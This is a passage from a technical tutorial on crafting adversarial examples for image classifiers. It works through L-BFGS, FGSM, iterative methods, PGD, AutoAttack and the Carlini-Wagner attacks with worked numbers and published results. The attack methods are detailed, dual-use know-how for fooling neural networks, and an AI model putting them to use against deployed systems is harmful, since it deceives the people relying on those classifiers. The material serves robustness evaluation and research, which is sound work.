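$$\text{minimise } c\,\|r\|_2 + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n.$$

Lowering the loss for the target label raises that label's probability. Unlike the predicted label, the loss changes gradually with the pixels, so the optimiser has a gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues leave the choice of loss open, and Tabacof and Valle use cross-entropy. The constant $c$ weights the distance from the original image, so lowering $c$ lets the image move further from the original to reduce the loss.

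Szegedy and colleagues say that this method would find the exact answer if the loss were convex, and that it gives an approximation for neural networks. With cross-entropy and more than two classes, the answer is not quite exact even if the loss is convex. Cross-entropy falls when probability is taken from any class other than the target, so part of the perturbation goes toward lowering classes that were not preventing the target from being the top prediction.

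### How L-BFGS searches

Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current image. Newton's method also uses the second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes, to estimate how far away the minimum is. But a table of second derivatives for $n$ pixel values has $n^2$ entries. Tabacof and Valle attacked OverFeat, an ImageNet network with 146,523 input values, for which the table would have more than 21 billion entries.

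L-BFGS (short for limited-memory Broyden-Fletcher-Goldfarb-Shanno) avoids the table by estimating the curvature from gradients it has already computed. Suppose that a function of one variable has slope $-6$ at position 0 and slope $-4$ at position 1. The slope has risen by 2 over a distance of 1, so it should reach zero after a further distance of 2, at position 3. With many pixels, the optimiser records each step $s$ and the change $y$ in the gradient between its two ends. It uses them to update a matrix $H$, which approximates the inverse of the table of second derivatives:

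$$H_{\text{new}} = (I - \rho\, s y^{T})\, H\, (I - \rho\, y s^{T}) + \rho\, s s^{T}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{y^{T}s}.$$

Multiplying this out shows that $H_{\text{new}}\, y = s$, so the new matrix converts the latest change in the gradient back into the step that caused it. The next step goes in the direction $-Hg$, where $g$ is the current gradient. The optimiser tries the full step first and accepts it only if the objective has fallen far enough and the slope along that direction has flattened enough, as *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes.

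"Limited-memory" means the optimiser keeps only the most recent pairs of $s$ and $y$ and computes $Hg$ from them without storing $H$. Tabacof and Valle kept 15 pairs, or about 4.4 million numbers for an OverFeat image.

The attack uses a variant, L-BFGS-B, to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. At each iteration, it moves the pixels downhill, stopping any that reach 0 or 1. It then holds those pixels fixed and uses the curvature estimate to adjust the others. The final image is therefore a valid input once its pixel values are rounded to whole grey levels.

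### Choosing the constant

The value of $c$ affects whether an image found this way counts as an adversarial example and how close it is to the original. For example, the four-pixel classifier has a margin of 0.45 at $x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, so it assigns label A, and the attacker wants B. Moving directly against the weights $w = (4, -2, 2, -1)$ lowers the margin fastest, by $\|w\|_2 = 5$ per unit of Euclidean distance.

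Moving in that direction lowers the cross-entropy loss for label B at a rate of $5\,p_A$ per unit of distance, where $p_A$ is the current probability of class A. Each unit of distance also adds a penalty of $c$, so the best image is where $5\,p_A = c$, provided that no pixel has reached a bound. The label changes once $p_A$ drops below 0.5, so the attack succeeds for any $c$ below 2.5. At the original image, $p_A$ is 0.61 and the loss falls at a rate of 3.05, so the image doesn't change if $c$ is above 3.05.

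| $c$ | $1/c$ | Distance $\|r\|_2$ | Probability of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.39 | A |
| 2.75 | 0.36 | 0.050 | 0.45 | A |
| 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.106 | 0.52 | B |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.171 | 0.60 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 0.367 | 0.80 | B |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.844 | 0.97 | B |

As $c$ rises towards 2.5, the distance of the successful images falls towards $0.45/5 = 0.09$, which is the exact distance to the boundary. The image approaches $(0.428, 0.536, 0.464, 0.518)$, where the margin is zero. In the last row the first pixel has reached 0 and can't go lower, so the rest of the change comes from the other three.

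The same thing happens with any loss, as long as the optimiser finds the true minimum. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the best perturbations for two constants $c_1 < c_2$, and write $L$ for the loss. Since each is the best for its own constant,

$$c_1\|r_1\| + L(r_1) \le c_1\|r_2\| + L(r_2), \qquad c_2\|r_2\| + L(r_2) \le c_2\|r_1\| + L(r_1).$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the losses and leaves $(c_2 - c_1)(\|r_2\| - \|r_1\|) \le 0$, so increasing $c$ never increases the size of the perturbation. When $c$ multiplies the distance, the closest adversarial example therefore comes from the largest $c$ that still produces one.

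The 2013 paper specifies the minimum $c$ above zero. Taken literally, that would move the four-pixel image towards $(0, 1, 0, 1)$, at a distance of 1, the furthest a valid image can be from the original. The wording is almost certainly a mistake, because the perturbations in the paper are tiny, but it has spread. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also multiplies the distance by $c$ and describes raising $c$ until an adversarial example appears, but raising it only pulls the image back towards the original.

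Moving the constant to the loss removes the confusion. Dividing the whole objective by $c$ gives $\|r\|_2 + C \cdot \text{loss}(x+r, l)$ with $C = 1/c$, and now the smallest successful constant is the one to look for. In the four-pixel example it lies just above 0.4. Tabacof and Valle wrote the problem this way in 2015, and Carlini and Wagner did the same for their own attacks a year later. (When Carlini and Wagner describe the 2013 attack, they leave $c$ on the distance but square the distance. This changes the useful values of $c$, and the four-pixel attack would succeed below about 13.9 instead of 2.5.)

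Tabacof and Valle also describe the search for $C$. They start from a very small value and double it until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between failure and success. On the four-pixel classifier, with a starting value of 0.03, the attack fails at 0.06, 0.12 and 0.24 and succeeds at 0.48. The halving stage then tests 0.24 (again, because their algorithm resets the lower end to zero), 0.36, 0.42, 0.39 and finally 0.405, where the attack succeeds at a distance of 0.095. Each trial is a complete L-BFGS-B run of up to 150 iterations. To save time, each run in the halving stage starts from the best perturbation found so far.

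Halving assumes a single point where failure turns into success. With two classes there is such a point, because the classifier predicts B exactly when B's loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. With three classes, the classifier predicts a target with probability 0.40 if the other two have 0.30 each, but not a target with probability 0.45 if another class has 0.50, even though the second target has the lower loss. The search can therefore miss the best constant even when L-BFGS doesn't settle in a poor local minimum.

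Even a perfect search would produce an image that has barely crossed the boundary. This is suitable for studying how sensitive a network is, but Biggio and Roli think it is the wrong test of security, because an attacker allowed to change the input by a given amount would use all of it to make the network as confident as possible in its error. Biggio and colleagues add that a defender can stop an attack that only just succeeds by shifting the decision threshold slightly. In the four-pixel example, lowering $c$ from 2.4 to 1 raises the probability of B from 0.52 to 0.80, but makes the perturbation about three and a half times as large.

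### AlexNet and the ostriches

Szegedy and colleagues report that on every network they studied, they found a close adversarial example for every image they tried. The best-known results are for AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012. The paper shows photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, each beside an altered copy that it labelled "ostrich". The researchers had to magnify the differences ten times to make them visible. They say they chose the images strictly at random and did not select the best results afterwards.

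The average root-mean-square distortion, $\|r\|_2/\sqrt{n}$, was 0.006508 over 64 examples. This is about 1.7 grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale, well under the 5 to 10 levels that Graese and colleagues give as the smallest difference people can see side by side. The L-BFGS paper gives $n$ only for MNIST. If $n$ counts all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, AlexNet's usual input size, the average Euclidean distance is about 2.5.

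Szegedy and colleagues also attacked a network with about a billion parameters, which others had trained without labels on roughly ten million images from YouTube. They added a car classifier on top, and small perturbations stopped it from recognising cars. They show only example images for this network and report no distortion figures.

### The MNIST measurements

The more systematic measurements are on MNIST, and none of them involve a convolutional network. Szegedy and colleagues say that they did not yet have MNIST results for convolutional models, and that their first experiments with AlexNet gave them reason to expect similar behaviour. For each of six other classifiers, they measured the average distortion needed to bring accuracy on the training set down to 0%. Multiplied by 28, these figures become Euclidean distances:

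| Classifier | Test error | Average minimum distortion | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.74 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.92 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.62 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.82 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units, then softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.41 |

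(Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and here its hidden layer supplies the features for the classifier.)

The two-layer networks made far fewer ordinary mistakes than the first linear classifier, but fooling them took about the same distortion, so good test accuracy evidently brought no extra protection. The linear classifier with the heaviest weight decay was the hardest to fool, but it also misclassified one test digit in five. Szegedy and colleagues had made its weight decay extreme to see whether adversarial examples would still exist, and found that they did.

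Heavy weight decay must have changed the relative sizes of the weights as well as shrinking them, because smaller weights alone do not explain the larger distances. Halving every weight and the bias of the four-pixel classifier halves both its margin and $\|w\|_2$, which leaves the boundary where it was.

These distortions are larger than AlexNet's. A value of 0.058 is about 15 grey levels and 0.14 is about 36, so people could probably see many of the changes in a side-by-side comparison, though the digits stay easy to read. The Euclidean distances don't show this difference because AlexNet's 2.5, though larger than most of the MNIST figures, is spread over 192 times as many values.

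The results for random noise show how much the direction of a perturbation matters. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either two-layer network, although it was larger than the adversarial perturbations that fooled them every time. At 0.3, the error rates were only 5% and 4.3%. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced accuracy to 51%. Without clipping of the pixel values, that noise has a Euclidean length of about 28, roughly 15 times that of the adversarial perturbations for the network with layers of 200 units.

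Szegedy and colleagues also found that many of the altered images fooled networks for which nobody had made them.

### Convolutional networks on both datasets

Tabacof and Valle filled the gap on MNIST two years later. They attacked a linear classifier with a test error of about 7.5%, a network with two convolutional layers and a test error of 0.8%, and OverFeat on ImageNet. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial images with randomly drawn targets.

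The standard deviation of the perturbation averaged 18.3 grey levels for the linear classifier, 23.0 for the convolutional network and 1.9 for OverFeat. The reported means, such as 118.4 for OverFeat, are too large to be actual changes in brightness, because the altered photographs look the same as the originals. They probably include the average pixel value that the researchers had subtracted from the images beforehand, which would not affect the standard deviations. The standard deviations are about 0.07, 0.09 and 0.007 when divided by 255. The values for the two MNIST classifiers are within the range Szegedy and colleagues found for other models, and the value for OverFeat is close to theirs for AlexNet. The 2013 results were therefore not specific to AlexNet or to networks without convolutions, although the convolutional digit classifier was no easier to fool than the linear one by this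 measure.

Tabacof and Valle then tested how isolated the adversarial images are. They added Gaussian noise of various strengths to each adversarial image and its original, 100 times at each strength, and recorded the labels. They needed considerably stronger noise to move all the adversarial images out of the wrong class than the perturbation that had put them there, and the difference was largest for OverFeat. An adversarial image therefore usually has many misclassified neighbours. The originals were even more stable under noise. These results are averages, and individual images varied widely. Some kept their label under almost any noise, while others lost it quickly.

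DeepFool, a later attack, repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest estimated boundary. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, it produced slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS and ran more than 30 times faster. Speed was the more obvious weakness of L-BFGS, the 2013 method, because it needs a series of optimisation runs for every image.

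## The fast gradient sign method

In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which replaces the long L-BFGS search with a single gradient computation. They wanted to generate adversarial examples quickly enough to add them to a network's training data, and they expected one gradient to work because they believed that networks behave almost linearly around an image.

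### Deriving the step

For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker would like to solve

$$\text{maximise } \text{loss}(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i.$$

The loss of a deep network is too irregular to maximise exactly, so FGSM uses a linear approximation of the loss at $x$. In this approximation, the perturbation changes the loss by $g_1\delta_1 + \dots + g_n\delta_n$, where $g$ is the input gradient. Each pixel value has its own term in the sum and its own limit, so the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ separately.

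Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If $g_i = 2$, the product $2\delta_i$ is largest at $\delta_i = 0.1$, where it equals 0.2. If $g_i = -2$, it is largest at $\delta_i = -0.1$, where it again equals 0.2. If $g_i$ is only 0.001, the best choice is still the full 0.1, although it gains almost nothing. If $g_i = 0$, the choice makes no difference and FGSM leaves the value alone. The answer in every case is $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i)$, so

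$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(x,y)\big).$$

Each pixel value contributes $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the predicted rise in the loss, which totals $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. The perturbation formula uses only the sign of each derivative because the L-infinity distance depends only on the largest change. Once one value has moved by $\varepsilon$, moving all the others by $\varepsilon$ does not increase the distance.

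The derivation still holds when the result is clipped to $[0,1]$. If brightening a white pixel would increase the linearized loss, the best choice for that pixel's term is to leave it at 1, the maximum allowed value.

### Away from the right label or towards a wrong one

The formula above is for an untargeted attack. A high loss for the correct label means a low probability for it, so the attacker adds the sign of the gradient and goes uphill. (An attacker who doesn't know the correct label can use the network's own prediction, which is the same thing for any image that the network classifies correctly.)

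In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target class $t$. A high loss now means a low probability for the label that the attacker wants, so the sign flips:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(x,t)\big).$$

The untargeted and targeted versions can push the network in different directions. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits are $-0.335$, $0.245$ and $0.090$. Gradient ascent lowers the first logit and raises the other two, the second more than the third. If the attacker targets the third class, the derivatives are $0.665$, $0.245$ and $-0.910$, and gradient descent raises the third logit and lowers the other two. With only two classes, the versions are the same because pushing the network away from one class pushes it towards the other.

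### The same problem with an L2 limit

The sign comes from the choice of distance. Suppose that the attacker limits the Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$ to $\varepsilon$ instead. The sum $g_1\delta_1 + \dots + g_n\delta_n$ equals $\|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. It is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient and has the full length allowed:

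$$\delta = \varepsilon\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The predicted rise in the loss is now $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. Pixels with large derivatives change a lot and the others change little, because every change uses up some of the permitted length.

The four-pixel classifier has weights $w = (4, -2, 2, -1)$ and a margin of 0.45 at $x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. The gradient of its loss for label A points opposite to $w$, so its signs are $(-, +, -, +)$, and each unit of $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin by $\|w\|_1 = 9$. The image therefore reaches the boundary at $\varepsilon = 0.45/9 = 0.05$. Under an L2 limit, it reaches the boundary at a distance of $0.45/\|w\|_2 = 0.45/5 = 0.09$.

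| Limit | Perturbation that reaches the boundary | L2 length | L-infinity size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | $(-0.05,\ 0.05,\ -0.05,\ 0.05)$ | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| L2 | $(-0.072,\ 0.036,\ -0.036,\ 0.018)$ | 0.09 | 0.072 |

Each perturbation is the smallest by its own measure but not by the other. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the margin is zero and the two labels tie. At $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the image becomes $(0.44, 0.56, 0.44, 0.56)$ and the margin is $0.45 - 0.54 = -0.09$, so the label is B. Of the sixteen ways to move all four pixels up or down by 0.06, only this one changes the label. Even reversing the change to the fourth pixel, which has the smallest weight, leaves the margin at 0.03.

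### Where the method is exact

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit. The loss for label A is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which rises whenever the margin $m$ falls, so maximising the loss is the same as minimising the margin, which is linear in the pixels. At $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the linear approximation gives a loss of 0.70 instead of the true 0.74, but this error does not affect which way each pixel should move.

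Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this case with logistic regression, a linear two-class classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the digits altered with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

The guarantee fails even for a linear classifier if there are three or more classes. The input gradient is a sum of the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities, but the best perturbation may move the input towards just one of them.

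In a deep network, the gradient itself changes as the pixels move, because ReLUs switch on and off. Consider a one-pixel network with margin

$$m(v) = |v - 0.46| - 0.02,$$

which two ReLUs can compute. At $v = 0.5$ the margin is 0.02 and the label is A. The gradient correctly indicates that the pixel should get darker. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ the pixel lands on 0.47, the margin is $-0.01$ and the attack succeeds. With $\varepsilon = 0.08$ it lands on 0.42, where the margin is 0.02 again, so the larger step has jumped over the adversarial examples and come out on the other side.

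Something similar seems to happen on real images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an Inception v3 network with a single targeted step towards the class it gave the lowest probability. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.4% to 27.2% at a limit of 8 grey levels, but only to 29.5% at a limit of 16. Every perturbation allowed at 8 levels is also allowed at 16, so a perfect attack would lower accuracy at least as much with the larger limit.

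### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on the MNIST test set. Softmax regression, a linear classifier with ten classes, mislabelled 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, which is deeper, mislabelled fewer of them (89.4%) but had a higher average confidence on its mistakes (97.6%). The same kind of maxout network mislabelled 0.94% of unaltered digits, so the attack accounts for nearly all of the maxout network's errors.

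With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered images and assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The researchers had preprocessed the images so that their values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. The largest change to any value was therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the range from black to white.

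The paper's most famous example is a photograph of a panda. The researchers computed the sign of the gradient for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, multiplied it by 0.007 and added it to the photograph. The altered photograph looks the same, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. According to the paper, 0.007 is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers, so each colour value changed by one grey level. One level would be 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so GoogLeNet's input scale must have been nearly twice as wide. Because the change is a whole level, saving the image to a file would not round it away.

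The $\varepsilon$ values of 0.25 on MNIST and 0.007 for the panda are not a direct comparison of MNIST and ImageNet networks, because the images and the measurements differ. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, against one for the panda. MNIST digits are nearly binary and stay legible after a change of 64 levels, but a photograph consists largely of intermediate shades and would be covered in heavy noise. Photographs also have many more pixel values, and in a linear model the small changes add up across all of them, so a much smaller $\varepsilon$ can have the same total effect. The 99.9% error rate on MNIST is for a whole test set, while the panda is one example. Kurakin and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports an FGSM error rate on ImageNet of about 63% to 69% for limits from 2 to 32 grey levels.

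### One gradient instead of thousands

FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass per image. The L-BFGS search described above can take up to 150 iterations for each trial value of the constant, and each iteration needs at least one gradient. Nine trials, as in the four-pixel example, could take 1,350 gradients or more. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their own attack, they ran 20 searches of 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image.

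This speed comes with larger perturbations. FGSM changes almost every value by the full $\varepsilon$, whether or not the change is needed to cause a misclassification. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, an MNIST perturbation can have an L2 norm of up to $0.25 \times 28 = 7$, while the L-BFGS perturbations for the two-layer MNIST networks averaged less than 2. The comparison is a little unfair to FGSM, which doesn't try to minimize the L2 norm. Carlini and Wagner describe it as designed to be fast rather than optimal.

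An attacker can bring the adversarial image somewhat closer to the original by trying several values of $\varepsilon$ and keeping the smallest one that works, as Carlini and Wagner did when they measured FGSM. The gradient signs are computed at the original image, so each further value requires a forward pass to check the label but no new gradient. However, all of the candidates lie in one fixed direction from the original, and if that direction doesn't lead to the target class, no value of $\varepsilon$ will work.

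### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, recompute the gradient and step again. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the basic iterative method in their work on printed photographs; others call it iterative gradient sign. Starting from $x_0 = x$, it repeats

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}\big\{x_k + \alpha\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(x_k, y)\big)\big\}.$$

The clipping operation keeps each value within $\varepsilon$ of the original image and within the valid range from 0 to 255. (Carlini and Wagner print a different formula, which starts from 0 and clips each step instead of the total change. Taken literally, it would start from a black image and never enforce the limit, so it is presumably a slip.)

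Kurakin and colleagues used a step $\alpha$ of one grey level and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$. At a limit of 16 that makes 20 steps, four more than a value needs to reach the edge of its range. A value can also reverse direction if the sign of its derivative changes between steps. In the one-pixel example, steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.08 would bring $v$ down to 0.46, where the margin is lowest, and the attack would succeed.

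In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, an ordinarily trained Inception v3 network had an accuracy of about 78% on unaltered ImageNet images.

| Attack | Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 4$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative, untargeted | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
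| Iterative towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Iteration greatly strengthened the targeted attack, which also improved with each increase in the limit. The untargeted iterative attack improved only slightly as the limit grew, and at 2 or 4 levels it was no better than the single targeted step. The choice of loss evidently mattered as well as iteration.

Carlini and Wagner's measurements of targeted attacks agree with this. For randomly chosen targets on CIFAR-10, the single-step attack succeeded on 51% of images and the iterated version on all, while the average L-infinity distance fell from 0.029 to 0.014. On ImageNet, iteration raised the success rate from 2% to 99%. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, both versions succeeded every time at an average distance of 0.004, about one grey level. A single step is often enough to cause some misclassification, but it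 usually fails to produce a specific label chosen from a thousand classes.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, observed that the iterative method is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to optimise a function within a limited region. The name sounds odd for an attack that climbs, but raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. For an L-infinity limit, the algorithm is:

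1. Add a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each pixel value, and clip the result to $[0,1]$.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move every value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction given by the sign.
4. Project the image back into the allowed region: return any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original to the limit, and clip to $[0,1]$.
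5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If there is time, restart from another random point, and count the attack as successful if any run changes the label.

Projection moves a point to the nearest point of the allowed region. For L-infinity this is the same clipping as before, so the random start is the main difference from the basic iterative method. Software libraries let users turn the random start on or off, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes. For an L2 limit, step 3 follows the normalised gradient $g/\|g\|_2$, and the projection scales any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$ down to length $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the perturbation $(0.3, 0.4)$ has length 0.5 and shrinks to $(0.15, 0.2)$.

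The step size and the number of steps should be chosen together, because after a random start a pixel value may need to move $2\varepsilon$, from one edge of its allowed range to the other. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, takes 20 steps of $0.25\varepsilon$, which can cover $5\varepsilon$, and restarts three times. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) sets $\alpha = 2.5\varepsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, so the total is $2.5\varepsilon$ for any $T$. In the original MNIST settings, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, which can cover only 0.4 of the 0.6 range.

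On an ordinary network, the extra work can seem unnecessary. FGSM alone brought the accuracy of one of their MNIST networks from 99.2% to 6.4%. The difference matters more on networks trained to resist attack. Here are the accuracies for two of these, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST and 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
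| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | not reported | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | not reported | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | not reported |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | not reported |
| PGD, 100 steps with 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

The last MNIST attack requires 2,000 gradient computations per image. It found errors on more than twice as many digits as FGSM did, so testing only with FGSM would have overestimated the robustness of both networks. Mądry and colleagues give a more striking example from an earlier paper, which reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.7$. An attacker who can change each pixel value by just over 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could have been that robust.

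They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss that PGD could not find.

### What researchers use now

The conjecture was too optimistic about PGD as people ran it in practice. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of its failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$. When progress stalls, it halves the step and continues from the best image found so far.

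The problem with cross-entropy is easy to reproduce. Multiplying logits of 2, 1 and 0 by 1,000 leaves the label unchanged, but the probability of the first class becomes 1 to within a computer's precision. The gradient is then exactly zero, its sign is zero too, and PGD doesn't move. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss that divides one difference between logits by another:

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

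where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. It equals $-0.5$ for both sets of logits. In tests on 43 models, the most reliable fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD brought that down to 54.00%, and Auto-PGD with the new loss to 48.53%, so the loss mattered more than the step size.

AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD on each of the two losses with FAB, which looks for a nearby decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Each gradient-based attack runs for 100 iterations, and the user doesn't have to tune anything. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack. They found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models.

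AutoAttack is now the standard test for final scores. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses it, and Bunzel (2026) took the scores of 186 models from that ranking for *VanillaBench*. The usual perturbation limits are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Plain PGD remains in everyday use, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Papers often use both. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), for example, uses ten-step PGD to choose between saved versions of a network during training and AutoAttack for the published result. FGSM is still used mainly as a quick baseline, as in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which lists it beside PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack.

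Even with 100 steps, PGD can rank classifiers misleadingly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports scores under both PGD and AutoAttack for a set of ImageNet classifiers at 4/255. For eleven of them, the AutoAttack score is 2.3 to 6.0 points lower. A wide residual network scores higher than a small transformer under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%).

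## The Carlini-Wagner attacks

Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, as Szegedy and colleagues had in 2013, rather than fixing a limit on the perturbation as FGSM and PGD do. They kept the L-BFGS attack's approach of minimising a distance plus a penalty, but tested alternatives for nearly every part of it, including the penalty, the treatment of the pixel bounds and the optimiser. From the results they built one attack each for the L2, L0 and L-infinity distances.

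### A penalty on logits

For an image $x$ and a target class $t$, the L2 attack minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\, f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $z_i(x')$ is the logit of class $i$. The inner part is the gap between the strongest competing logit and the target's, which turns negative once the target takes the lead.

The constant $\kappa$ sets how large that lead must be before the penalty stops falling. With $\kappa = 0$, which Carlini and Wagner used in their comparisons, the attack gains nothing by going past the boundary. With $\kappa = 5$, the penalty keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 5. This requires a larger perturbation, but the network misclassifies the image more confidently, and the image is more likely to fool other networks too. For an untargeted attack, the gap becomes $z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$, where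 $y$ is the correct label.

The four-pixel classifier shows what the cut-off does. Its margin at $x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ is 0.45, and moving straight against the weights lowers the margin by 5 per unit of distance. With $\kappa = 0$ and class B as the target, the objective at distance $d$ is

$$d^2 + c \max(0.45 - 5d,\ 0).$$

Before the boundary its slope is $2d - 5c$, so the minimum is at $d = 2.5c$ as long as that is less than 0.09. For $c = 0.02$ the image stops at a distance of 0.05 and keeps label A. From $c = 0.036$ on, the minimum is at 0.09, exactly on the boundary, and increasing $c$ further doesn't move it. (On the boundary the two labels tie, and any $\kappa$ above zero tips the image into B.)

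Replacing the logit penalty with the cross-entropy loss for label B gives quite different results:

| $c$ | Distance with the logit penalty | Distance with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.050 (label A) | 0.029 (label A) |
| 0.036 | 0.090 (boundary) | 0.050 (label A) |
| 0.072 | 0.090 (boundary) | 0.090 (boundary) |
| 0.2 | 0.090 (boundary) | 0.189 (label B) |
| 1 | 0.090 (boundary) | 0.414 (label B) |

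Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the classifier grows more confident in the new label, so only a value of $c$ just above 0.072 gives an adversarial example close to the original image. With the logit penalty, any large enough $c$ gives one.

Carlini and Wagner found that, on their MNIST network, attacks using the logit penalty rarely succeeded when its weight $c$ was below 0.1. When $c$ was above 1, the attacks always succeeded, but the images they found were further from the originals. With a large $c$, the first steps of the search lower the penalty as fast as possible, regardless of distance, and the search can then settle in a poor local minimum.

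### Keeping every pixel between 0 and 1

L-BFGS-B handles bounds on the pixels by itself, but many optimisers do not. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways around this:

- *Projected gradient descent* takes a step and then clips every value to $[0,1]$. This can work badly with momentum, where the optimiser carries part of each step over into the next, because the clipping changes the image between steps.
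- *Clipped gradient descent* lets the values leave the range but clips them inside the penalty. If a value climbs well above 1, a small change to it no longer affects the clipped image. Its derivative is then zero, and the penalty gives the optimiser no reason to bring it back.
- *Change of variables* replaces each pixel value with a function of a new, unbounded variable $w_i$.

The third method uses the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function that always lies between $-1$ and $1$:

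$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big).$$

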